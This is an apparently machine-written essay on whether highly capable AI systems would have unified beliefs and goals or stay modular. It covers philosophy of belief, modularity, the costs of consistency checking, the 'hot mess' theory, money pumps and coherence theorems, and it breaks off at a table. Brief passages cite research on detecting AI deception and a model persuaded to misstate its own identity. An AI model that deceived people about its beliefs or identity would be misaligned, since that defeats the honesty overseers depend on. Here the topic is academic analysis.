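# Modular and non-unitary minds: whether a more capable intelligence would still hold beliefs

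## What it means to hold beliefs, and what it means to be modular

People predict one another mostly by guessing what others believe and want. If a woman thinks the last train leaves at eleven and wants to sleep at home, her colleagues can predict, without examining her brain, that she will start looking for her coat at half past ten. A description that predicts what a system will do from what it believes and wants is called a belief-desire description. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence takes this form. Asking whether a machine is honest, or what it wants, assumes that it has beliefs and goals that somebody could write down.

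That supposition may fail for minds much more capable than human ones. A very capable agent could consist of many sub-systems, each with its own picture of the world and its own aims, and these might never merge into a single set. In a unified mind, by contrast, the parts draw on one shared, largely consistent set of beliefs and goals. Observers could still say that the divided agent "believes the price will fall and wants to sell", and this description might usually be useful to them. But it would be a lossy approximation, which is shorter than the full facts and gets some of them wrong.

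This hypothesis raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether minds become more unified as they become more capable, which evidence could settle, at least in principle. The second is whether a system must be unified before anyone can correctly describe it as believing something. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Someone might expect superhuman systems to stay divided and still credit them with beliefs, much as newspapers say a government believes a treaty will hold while two of its ministries disagree. Someone else might insist that belief requires unity and still expect capable systems to have beliefs, because she expects them to be unified.

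### How beliefs and desires predict action

In *Belief* (2025), an encyclopedia entry on the cognitive science of belief, Mandelbaum and Ballarini give the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. The explanation needs both parts, since a belief about beer doesn't move anyone who doesn't want any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) draws the general lesson that no single belief produces a fixed behaviour, so an observer cannot infer one belief from one act. A person who expects rain, for example, will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and she minds getting wet.

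Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call belief, desire and action the "intentional triad". An observer who knows any two can often make a reasonable guess at the third. This works rather well with animals because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover what they want in most situations, so what a dog does is good evidence of what it believes. Language models are harder because nobody is sure what drives them, if anything does. An observer who knows neither a model's beliefs nor its desires will find that many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour.

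Even people's beliefs can be somewhat indeterminate. Smith and his co-authors imagine someone who reaches the office and says he has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes that it is in the bedroom, that it is on a flat surface, or that it is in a coat pocket. This modest indeterminacy does little harm to prediction.

A more serious gap opens if the behaviour lacks the right structure. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes software that infers from an agent's path which kinds of activity the agent prefers, which places it believes are available, and where it is heading. The paper explicitly assumes that the agent behaves as if beliefs, desires and intentions of this sort produced its movements. If it does not, the quantities that the software tries to infer are not well defined. Software of this kind would presumably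 still report a belief for an agent that had no single belief, and the report would look like any other.

### What makes it true that something believes

Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with predicting from physical laws and predicting from a system's function. In the Stanford entry's examples, we can use physical laws to predict the arc of a diver's fall, and our knowledge of what a heart is for to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Neither method is much help in explaining why Heddy is boarding up her windows, stocking up on food and making phone calls. We can explain all three activities by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming.

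Dennett held a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and he thought having a belief required nothing more. His defence depends on the idea that such predictions pick up real patterns. Donald Davidson, starting from language, reached the related view that a believer is a being whose utterances and actions an outsider could, in principle, interpret as rational. Both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes do equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which is right. Dennett also accepted that a good enough chess program has beliefs, for instance about whether its opponent will give up a rook for a pawn.

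Representationalism holds that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and functions as a belief. When Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, something in his head comes to represent that fact, stays there for days, and then causes him to mention it to his daughter during a video about molluscs. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, took such states to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Such a sentence must be stored and also ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants.

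Neither definition mentions unity, but each brings it in indirectly. An interpretationist should care about conflict between a system's parts to the extent that it makes predictions less accurate, and Dennett asks only for substantial accuracy, not perfection. For a representationalist, much depends on what role a state must play to count as a belief. If it must be available to all of the system's reasoning, a state that only one part can use does not qualify. If availability to some of the reasoning is enough, one system can hold two contradictory beliefs, perhaps in separate fragments, which are bodies of belief that are each consistent and guide behaviour only in some contexts.

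It is disputed whether present AI systems believe anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, systems in which stored sentences directly shape what the agent does, would have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. The paper allows that machines may not qualify if belief is defined by whatever role psychologists find it playing in humans, because machines differ so much from humans inside. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a different objection, that a system's outputs may not reflect stable internal states that play the role of belief, and treats the matter as largely empirical. That seems right, but a system could have stable states of this kind and some of them could contradict others, so evidence that machines believe things would not yet be evidence that they are unified.

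### Modules, strict and loose

Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* established the word "module" in the study of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he used to identify a module, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic way of breaking down. A module need not have all nine, and it can have each to a greater or lesser degree. According to Samuels's *Modularity* (2026), Fodor treated two of these features as central and many of the others as symptoms.

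The first mark is informational encapsulation, which means that a module processing an input cannot draw on much of what the rest of the organism knows. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length with arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other. The lines look unequal even to a person who has just measured them, because the result of the measurement does not reach the process that produces the appearance. The second mark is domain specificity, a limit on what a module can take as input. For example, a mechanism that recognises faces but can do nothing with sentences is domain-specific.

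Fodor applied this account to perception and language, but not to belief. He argued that anything a person knows might bear on anything else, so the process that settles what to believe cannot be encapsulated. In his view, modules pass their outputs to a central system, where beliefs form. Taken strictly, this means that a person who knows the Müller-Lyer lines are equal but still sees them as unequal has only one belief about their lengths.

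The hypothesis of a divided superhuman mind therefore needs a looser definition of a module. Peter Carruthers, who thinks that human minds are modular throughout, allows a module to use some outside information so long as it cannot use all of it. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a 1962 essay on complex systems in general, offers an older and weaker idea. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another.

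Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* at a rate *r*<sub>ij</sub> for each degree of difference between them, the temperature *T*<sub>i</sub> changes roughly in proportion to the sum, over all *j*, of *r*<sub>ij</sub>(*T*<sub>j</sub> − *T*<sub>i</sub>). In Simon's illustrative numbers, *r*<sub>ij</sub> is 100 for neighbouring cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall. If temperatures start out scattered at random, each room evens out internally after several hours, though large differences between rooms may remain. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it responds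 to the other rooms only through their average temperatures.

Simon was interested in how simply such a system can be described. Once the temperature within each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough for a nearly complete description, and the ones in the cubicles are superfluous. A belief-desire description of a whole agent is more like one thermometer for the entire building. It is accurate after the heat has spread between rooms, but before then it is misleading to the extent that the rooms differ. The analogy is imperfect because heat in a sealed building always evens out eventually, while an agent's beliefs may not, since new information keeps arriving and may not reach every part of the agent.

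For a mind, the useful sense of "module" lies between Fodor's and Simon's. A module in this sense is a part that does its own job with limited access to the information in other parts. It need not be innate, fast or tied to one spot in the brain.

### Separate parts, disunity and noise

A mind can have modules, or give erratic answers, without being at odds with itself. Disunity here means a stable conflict between what different parts of one system treat as true or worth pursuing. Noise is variation in a system's output when the same situation recurs. Each can occur without the other, and neither requires modules.

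A ship could have two unconnected navigation computers that each hold the same correct chart and give the same position every time an officer asks. These parts would be separate, but there would be no conflict between them and no noise in their answers.

A town directory kept as one table with one search routine can still contain conflicting entries. Suppose a bakery changed its name and is listed under both names, with a closing time of six under the old name and eight under the new one. Anyone who searches by the old name will always get six. No barrier divides the table, and the routine can reach every row, but the conflict will remain until somebody compares the two entries.

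The third case is a kitchen scale that reads 498 grams, then 503, then 500 for the same bag of flour. The scale has one sensor and no conflicting record of the weight, so the variation is noise, and averaging many readings will give the value they scatter around. Averaging doesn't help with the directory, because the mean of its two closing times is seven o'clock and the bakery never closes at seven.

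The examples of the scale and the directory suggest a practical way to tell noise from disunity. A researcher first repeats a question under identical conditions and measures the noise by how far the answers spread. The researcher then changes something that should make no difference, such as the name used to look up the bakery, and repeats the question. If the answer shifts by more than the spread, and in the same direction each time, noise is not enough to explain the shift. Disunity might explain it, but the change may have mattered after all.

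Conflict and separation often do go together, as in the case of a delivery robot whose parts use different sources of information. The part that talks to customers relies on a town guide that the company loaded in the spring, which lists the river bridge as open. The part that plans routes uses a live road feed, which has listed the bridge as closed since a lorry damaged it. The speech part doesn't receive this road data. When a customer on the far bank asks whether the bridge is open, the robot tells her that it is, then drives two kilometres upstream to the next crossing, and it does the same with another customer the following day.

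If we assume the robot believes the bridge is open and wants to deliver quickly, we can predict what it tells customers but not the route it takes. If we assume it believes the bridge is closed, we can predict its route but not what it tells customers. We can explain both by assuming that it knows the bridge is closed and wants customers to think otherwise. This is the most alarming of the three explanations, and the triad makes it easy to reach, because we can explain almost any mismatch between belief and action by inventing a desire.

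The explanation that the robot is lying can still fail. If a customer offers to collect her parcel in the middle of the bridge, the robot agrees, then drives upstream and misses her. A robot that wanted to deliver parcels would have no reason to tell that lie. The account that gets everything right names two parts of the robot and states what each treats as true, and it is longer than any of the others.

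### How a language model works

Most of the evidence about real systems comes from language models, which are neural networks that predict the next small piece of a text. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its context is the text it is currently working from, including any instructions from a developer and the conversation so far. To extend the text, a computer runs the context through the weights. This produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change with the context. The final step gives a probability for each possible next piece. Software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. An instance is the model running in one conversation. Thousands of instances can run on the same weights at once, and by default none can access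 another's context.

The random choice is an obvious source of noise, so two different answers to one question prove little by themselves. Changes of context are more interesting. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini, a Google model, an opening instruction saying it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts that verged on an attack. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They thought it more likely that the context had changed what the model believed about itself than that the model was simply obeying its instructions. If they are right, one set of weights supports the belief "I am Gemini" in one conversation and "I am Qwen" in the next. This is one believer in conflict with itself if the believer is the weights, or two believers who differ if the believer is the instance.

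## The view that capable minds stay modular

The human mind is the obvious precedent for a capable mind that stays divided. It is the most capable general intelligence studied at length, and several prominent theorists think it consists of specialised parts, even in its higher reasoning. If they are right, people became this intelligent without becoming unified, and anyone who expects minds to become unified at some higher level of intelligence needs a further reason.

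### The human precedent

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a large number of simple processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. In his example of a child playing with blocks, an agent called Builder adds to a tower while another, Wrecker, pushes to knock it down. Both work under a third agent, Play, which competes with agents such as Eat and Sleep for control of the child. If the conflict between Builder and Wrecker goes on too long, Play weakens and the child may wander off to find food. An observer who says that the child wants to build a tower is right only while Builder dominates. If Minsky was right, human minds have conflicting aims as well as separate parts. But his book is a sketch of how a mind might work and contains few experiments.

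In *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "module" loosely, for a functional part that can work or fail on its own, like the tape deck in a hi-fi. Brain injuries suggest that the mind has such parts. One man with severe aphasia had lost his grammar but could still reason about what other people were thinking and find the fault in a complex machine.

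Experiments on disorientation are more revealing, because the separation between modules appears only in some conditions. Researchers showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and in the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They ignored a heavy scent or a pattern on one wall that would have distinguished the two corners, though rats can use such cues in other circumstances. Children under six or seven make the same mistake in a room with one brightly coloured wall. Adults do too if they have to repeat a stream of speech as they hear it, but not if they have to repeat a complex rhythm. Carruthers concludes that adults use language to combine the outputs of separate modules. If so, adults still have the modules, and combining their outputs is extra work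 that a second task can interrupt.

Persistent visual illusions also suggest that the parts of a mind stay separate even after a great deal of learning. A psychologist who has spent her career studying the Müller-Lyer figure still sees one line as longer, though she knows they are equal.

Fodor emphasized such illusions, but he did not think belief was modular. Carruthers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, extends modules even to reasoning and planning. Fodor's model for belief was science, in which a finding from any field may bear on a hypothesis in any other. Suppose a man wonders whether his neighbour is away. He may consider the uncollected post, the dates of the school holidays and a strike at the airport, and nobody could have listed in advance all the facts that might matter. A module for thinking about neighbours that had no access to news about airports could easily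 get the answer wrong.

Carruthers replies that science is a poor model for what goes on in one head, because it is a public activity shared by many people. This weakens the analogy, but the man with the absent neighbour isn't doing science. Carruthers himself accepts that people can combine almost any ideas they like, and that there seem to be no specific limits on how they reason about what to do. Even on his account, information from different modules can be combined, because the language faculty, itself a module, takes in what the others produce and joins it together.

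Carruthers's account also keeps beliefs and desires. A desert ant that has found food represents the food's distance and bearing from its nest, and it can use that representation either to carry food straight home or to return for more. Carruthers imagines a very simple animal that decides what to do in a similar way. It takes its strongest desire, say for water, and looks for a belief about what action would get it water. If it can take that action immediately, it does. Otherwise it looks for a belief about how to make the action possible, and after a fixed number of steps it gives up and turns to its next desire. This system can link beliefs into a chain of means and ends, but it can't do much else with them, such as check whether two of them conflict, which people can do at least sometimes. The human precedent therefore supports the view that capable minds have separate parts much better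 than it supports the view that they are disunified.

It is also unclear how much of the case for human modules applies to machines. Carruthers argues that evolution tends to meet each new problem with a new special-purpose mechanism. Just as the heart and liver are separate organs, he argues, we should expect separate mechanisms for estimating numbers and for working out what people think. *Structural flaws* (2008), a reply to a later version of this argument, objects that a modular design is not necessarily the best one, and that even if it were, this alone would not show that it had evolved. Villena, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, finds the case for massive modularity inadequate as a claim about what the mind is, but suggests valuing it as a way of generating hypotheses about the mind. The argument is even weaker for machines. Natural selection has to make new structures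 out of old ones, as when wings became penguins' flippers, while training can adjust all of a neural network's weights together.

### What consistency costs

Carruthers has another argument that would apply to machines, because it concerns computation rather than ancestry. He reasons that the mind is a computational system, and that a process that had to consult everything in the mind would need far more steps than any real system could carry out. He concludes that the mind must consist wholly or largely of modules. Fodor accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion, inferring instead that psychologists cannot yet even begin to explain belief as computation.

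*Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988) quantifies how hard it is for an agent to check that its beliefs are consistent. Suppose the beliefs all concern *n* independent propositions, each either true or false. The most straightforward method is a truth table, which has one row for every combination of true and false, or 2<sup>n</sup> rows in total. The agent goes through the table looking for a row on which all its beliefs are true. If it reaches the end without finding one, its beliefs are inconsistent.

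Cherniak gave this agent an absurdly fast computer, which checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton. That is about 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> rows a second. He let it run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe:

(2 × 10<sup>10</sup> years) × (3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds per year) × (2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> rows per second) ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows

A table for 138 propositions has 2<sup>138</sup> rows, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>, so the computer would be roughly halfway through. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by one proposition. Each additional proposition doubles the number of rows, so a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more propositions. Cherniak roughly estimates that a person has 2.3 million memories, facts, concepts and goals.

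Perfect consistency would be out of reach even with unlimited time. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that when beliefs involve words like "all" and "some", no procedure can settle in every case whether a given conclusion follows from them.

But an agent that doesn't need to be perfect can use much faster methods than a truth table, which is about the slowest available. Computer scientists call the underlying problem satisfiability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that it comes up in practical work such as scheduling conference sessions or designing circuit boards. Programs for such work often handle many thousands of propositions, because real problems have structure that lets a program skip most of the table. For example, if one belief establishes that a proposition is false, the program can rule out half the rows at once. Nobody has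 found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but an agent can do well without handling the worst case.

An agent can reduce the work further by grouping the propositions. If it sorts the 138 propositions into thirteen groups of ten and one of eight, then checks each group separately, it has 13 × 2<sup>10</sup> + 2<sup>8</sup> = 13,568 rows to check, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. But it will miss any contradiction that appears only when it considers two groups together.

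Or it could look only for contradictions among a few items at a time. Cherniak's 2.3 million items form about 2.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> pairs. Even if comparing two items took only a single step, a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 45 minutes to check every pair. Triples would take it about 64 years, and sets of four about 37 million years. A thousand such computers would finish the triples in a little over three weeks.

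Partial checking avoids Cherniak's limit. His calculation rules out a mind with no contradictions, but a unified mind's beliefs need only be largely consistent.

Another problem for Carruthers's argument is that a process can be quick because it consults only a few facts on each occasion, even if no barrier keeps it from the rest. Psychologists who study simple heuristics, which are quick rules that use little information, think much human reasoning works like this. Carruthers concedes in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008) that their programme undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers generally understand it. He still defends massive modularity, but the modules he argues for in *Massively Modular Models of Mind* need not be encapsulated. If a module can look anything up, we can infer little about whether a mind's beliefs conflict from the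 fact that it has modules.

Cherniak (1983) gives a better argument for division in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*. A person can keep only about six items in mind at once. Everything else she knows sits in long-term memory, where beliefs hardly interact. She doesn't have time to search all of it, and a random search would rarely turn up what she needs. Her memory must therefore group related items together, so that she can search only the compartment that looks relevant. As a result, she will often miss conflicts between beliefs in different compartments, and useful conclusions she could draw by combining them.

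Cherniak gives the example of Smith, who holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light, so what he knows about ignition doesn't come to mind. Scientists can also fail to connect things they know. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, and so never considered that moulds might release something that stops bacteria.

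These people failed to put two true beliefs together, but that alone doesn't make their minds divided. No part of Smith treats the match as if it had no flame. The strongest argument for a divided mind is that compartments also allow real conflicts between beliefs to last. If Smith learns that a road has closed and updates the beliefs in one compartment, a belief that depends on the road being open may survive in another, and he may act on it for years in situations that call up only the second compartment.

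Cherniak points out that compartments can be useful because they limit the damage from an error. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if a mind drew every consequence of its beliefs, a single mistake that created a contradiction could lead it to believe everything. But he doesn't think a memory can be divided without limit. If it had too many small compartments, their contents would never inform one another, and he would no longer say that its owner had beliefs. If it had a few large and sharply separate compartments, he would be inclined to speak of a split personality.

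Minds need compartments because they store more than they can consider at once. A much more capable artificial mind might consider far more than six items at a time, and it could spend idle hours comparing old beliefs, which people don't do well. But it would probably also store far more and take in new information faster. Its divisions could shrink or grow, depending on whether the amount it can consider grows faster than the amount it stores, and Cherniak's argument doesn't establish which would happen.

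### Complex systems and single goals

A mind could have consistent beliefs and still pursue no consistent goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) expects this of very intelligent machines. He disputes the assumption, common in arguments about AI risk, that a superintelligent system would direct all its behaviour at one well-defined goal. Pursuing only one goal is an extremely strong constraint on what a system does, and complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so he expects the constraint to become harder to satisfy as systems become more intelligent. His alternative, which he calls the hot mess theory, is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

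Engineers do train AI systems to optimise something, but Sohl-Dickstein argues in a footnote that people mostly use trained models for tasks unlike the ones in training. For example, a language model learns to predict text, and then somebody asks it for advice about a lease. Reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, usually has no fixed objective even during training. Often one network chooses actions while a second learns to estimate how good they are, and each keeps changing in response to the other.

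He compares this to a non-conservative dynamical system. A hiker who always walks downhill gets lower with every step, so her height measures her progress. A non-conservative system may have no such quantity. For example, if two people play rock, paper, scissors and each keeps switching to whatever beats the other's last choice, they can cycle forever without getting better at anything. If training works like this, a trained system need not optimise any one thing. It might still come to do so, and developers who reward a system for completing long tasks push it somewhat in that direction.

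To test his theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the people who ranked them had also helped list them. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Machine-learning models were also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

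These are opinions from a small group of similar people, and Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot. Anthropic likewise describes its result as a subjective judgement. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so it is hard to know what they were ranking. It may have been simplicity, a possibility Sohl-Dickstein himself raises by comparing a sea anemone with a crow. The anemone does very little, so it is easy to describe everything it does as the pursuit of food and safety. The crow does much more, and an observer who can't see the purpose of many of its actions will call it less coherent, even if every action has one.

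The list of institutions may also be biased, because people tend to list organisations they have heard of. An organisation can become well known by being intelligent or by pursuing one aim relentlessly, so those that do neither are less likely to be listed. Their absence would make intelligence and coherence look opposed even if they were unrelated. The survey is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent things are less coherent, though none of this shows that intelligent things are coherent.

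Sohl-Dickstein notes that even if the theory is right, a less coherent system might get more done, because its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability still rises fivefold.

More importantly, this kind of incoherence may just be noise. The instructions for ranking coherence covered erratic behaviour, inconsistent goals and self-sabotage together, so a low rank could reflect any of them. Elsewhere Sohl-Dickstein states his theory more exactly, in terms of bias, which is a system's consistent departure from what people want, and variance, which is the unpredictable scatter in what it does. He predicts that when a superintelligent system fails, variance will account for most of the failure. *The Hot Mess of AI*, the experimental follow-up,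 measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. But a system whose parts disagree can have almost no variance. The delivery robot that tells customers the bridge is open and then avoids it does the same thing every day. Evidence that capable systems have high variance would therefore support the hot mess theory without showing that their parts disagree.

Sohl-Dickstein's remarks about language models are closer to the question of disunity. He observed that when the models of early 2023 misbehaved, their behavior depended on small details of wording and on the random seed. His essay doesn't separate these two sources of variation. Variation from the seed is noise, but a model that reliably gives different answers to two wordings of the same question may have a real conflict in what it treats as true.

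### Broad capability from bounded services

Engineers might also build divided systems because dividing a system is a good way to build it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) complains that discussions of superintelligence typically imagine a single mind rationally pursuing its goals, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He prefers to start from the services AI systems perform for people, such as translating a document or designing a component.

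Drexler thinks a collection of bounded services could become as general as any single mind, provided that some of those services develop new ones. When a client needs something that no existing service can do, the development services add one that can. If they can also improve the methods of AI research, the collection gets better at improving itself. This doesn't require an agent with goals that span every task. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and the collection as a whole would have general intelligence. He also expects this arrangement to be safer.

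A critic could object that narrow tasks often need broad knowledge. A translator who knows nothing about the world will make absurd mistakes with ambiguous words. Drexler accepts that world knowledge improves translation. But he argues that developers can limit what a system is for without limiting what it knows, and can train specialised modules on overlapping subjects. This is a sensible answer, and it means his services could be separate without disagreeing about anything, just as an electrician and a plumber can do different jobs from the same floor plan.

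Drexler maintains that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, which is a single scale that ranks every outcome. Suppose, as in a well-known example from voting theory, that three services choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. The first prefers A, then B, then C; the second prefers B, then C, then A; and the third prefers C, then A, then B. Each ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the winner depends on which two plans come up for the final vote. Making each service more intelligent would not remove this disunity of goals, but it would disappear if one service had the final say or if the developers gave all three the same ranking. Drexler's model therefore allows disunity but does not make it inevitable.

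The AI products of 2025 and 2026 fit his picture only in part. A single general-purpose model now often does the translating, programming and planning that might have gone to separate services. Developers add other components, such as search engines, programs that run code, and filters that screen requests. Some products also run several instances of the model on one job. For example, one instance might write a program while another tests it. The parts of these products have limited access to one another's information, as the services model would lead us to expect. But parts that are instances of one model share the same weights, and differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have read since they started.

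When a product uses instances of the same model to write and test code, the testing instance may have an old copy of the specification and keep rejecting code that the writing instance treats as correct. The product is disunified for as long as the two have this stable disagreement about what the program should do. Sending both instances the current specification will probably end the conflict, but it might not be enough if the model's weights themselves supported conflicting answers to the same question.

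## The view that greater capability brings unity

People who expect capable minds to be unified argue that conflict between a system's parts wastes time, money or energy it could have used. For example, when one instance of a model writes code and another keeps rejecting it because of an old specification, the product uses up computing time and delivers nothing, so whoever runs it has a reason to settle the disagreement. A developer who rewards finished work also reinforces whatever wastes less, and a company whose systems waste less can undercut its rivals. A system that can rewrite itself might find and remove such conflicts itself. On this view, a more capable system should be better at removing conflict, so unity should rise with capability.

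### Money pumps

The usual illustration of how inconsistency can harm an agent is a money pump, an imagined series of trades that the agent willingly accepts but that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 30 in cash. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 each time. It now has A again but only 27 in cash, and after nine more rounds it has A and no money.

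As a group, the three services in Drexler's voting example also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although each service ranks the plans consistently. A trader could therefore drain a fund that they spend by majority vote, but could not do the same to a fund controlled by a single service. The group can also lose resources without a trader. If A, B and C are bays in a warehouse, and the services keep voting to move a pallet from one bay to the next, they waste fuel each time the pallet returns to where it started.

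An agent with a memory can stop after one cycle, having lost only 3. But then it no longer always swaps A for C when it can, so its choices depend on its history as well as its current options.

Conflicting beliefs can also produce a sure loss, through a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose one part of an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and another part thinks there is a 60% chance of dry weather. The first will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and the second will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 120 and gets back 100 whatever the weather.

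This loss occurs only because both parts bet on the same question with the same money. The delivery robot's conflict about the bridge causes problems only on the rare day when a customer wants to meet it at the bridge.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices fit a single scale of value. They considered choices between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

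- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

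The conclusion is that such an agent behaves as if it gave each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), called its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility:

*p*<sub>1</sub>*u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*u*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the four conditions is not an expected-utility maximiser.

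An observer can find an agent's utilities by offering it gambles. Say the agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. The observer sets the car's utility at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a 20% chance of the car, the bicycle's utility is 0.2. The agent will then prefer a 50% chance of a bicycle, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, to a 9% chance of the car, with an expected utility of 0.09.

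The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a similar result that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. An agent that meets Savage's conditions can therefore be described as having beliefs and desires that fit everything it chooses. But both results concern only the choices, not how the agent produces them, so a thousand modules could jointly meet the conditions.

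They also don't address losses. Anyone who argues that capable agents will be unified because they avoid waste has to show that an agent that breaks the conditions must waste something.

### Avoiding sure losses with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has shown this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he defines a "coherence theorem" as a proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it. He finds that none of the results usually cited is such a proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness, and Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the general claim more precise and argues that it is false.

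One critic objected that the same reasoning would imply there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since those have assumptions too. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier writers had. His reason for doubting completeness matters more than the argument about the word "theorem".

An agent may have no preference between two things because it values them equally or because it cannot compare them. Thornley distinguishes these cases by slightly improving one of the options. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But somebody who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which an agent with complete preferences cannot have.

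A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent owns the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers it the album for both. It has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers only the egg for the album. The agent again has no preference, and if it accepts, it has given up a dollar for nothing.

But the agent doesn't have to accept. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

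A simpler rule is to trade only for something strictly better. This also keeps the agent from losing the dollar, but it can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the agent has only the egg, and the trader offers to swap the album for it, then to take the album back in return for the egg plus a dollar. An agent following this rule refuses the first swap, so it never gets the extra dollar.

Thornley's reply does not work for cyclic preferences. In the discussion of his essay, a critic proved that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have such preferences, and Thornley accepted the proof. So the threat of sure losses is a good reason to expect capable agents to avoid cyclic preferences, but a much weaker reason to expect them to rank everything on one scale.

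The rule also works only if the part considering a trade knows what the agent has already turned down, and in a divided mind it might not. If one module gave up the egg and the dollar, and another is later offered the egg alone, the second has no reason to refuse unless it knows about the earlier trade. An agent can do without complete preferences, but its parts may then need to share more information.

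### A committee that nobody can exploit

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in *Why Subagents?* that a group of agents with different goals can be safe from money pumps without having a single goal. He and David Lorell later used a pizza order to explain both this argument and their reason for rejecting it, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). David and John share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

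| Utility to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
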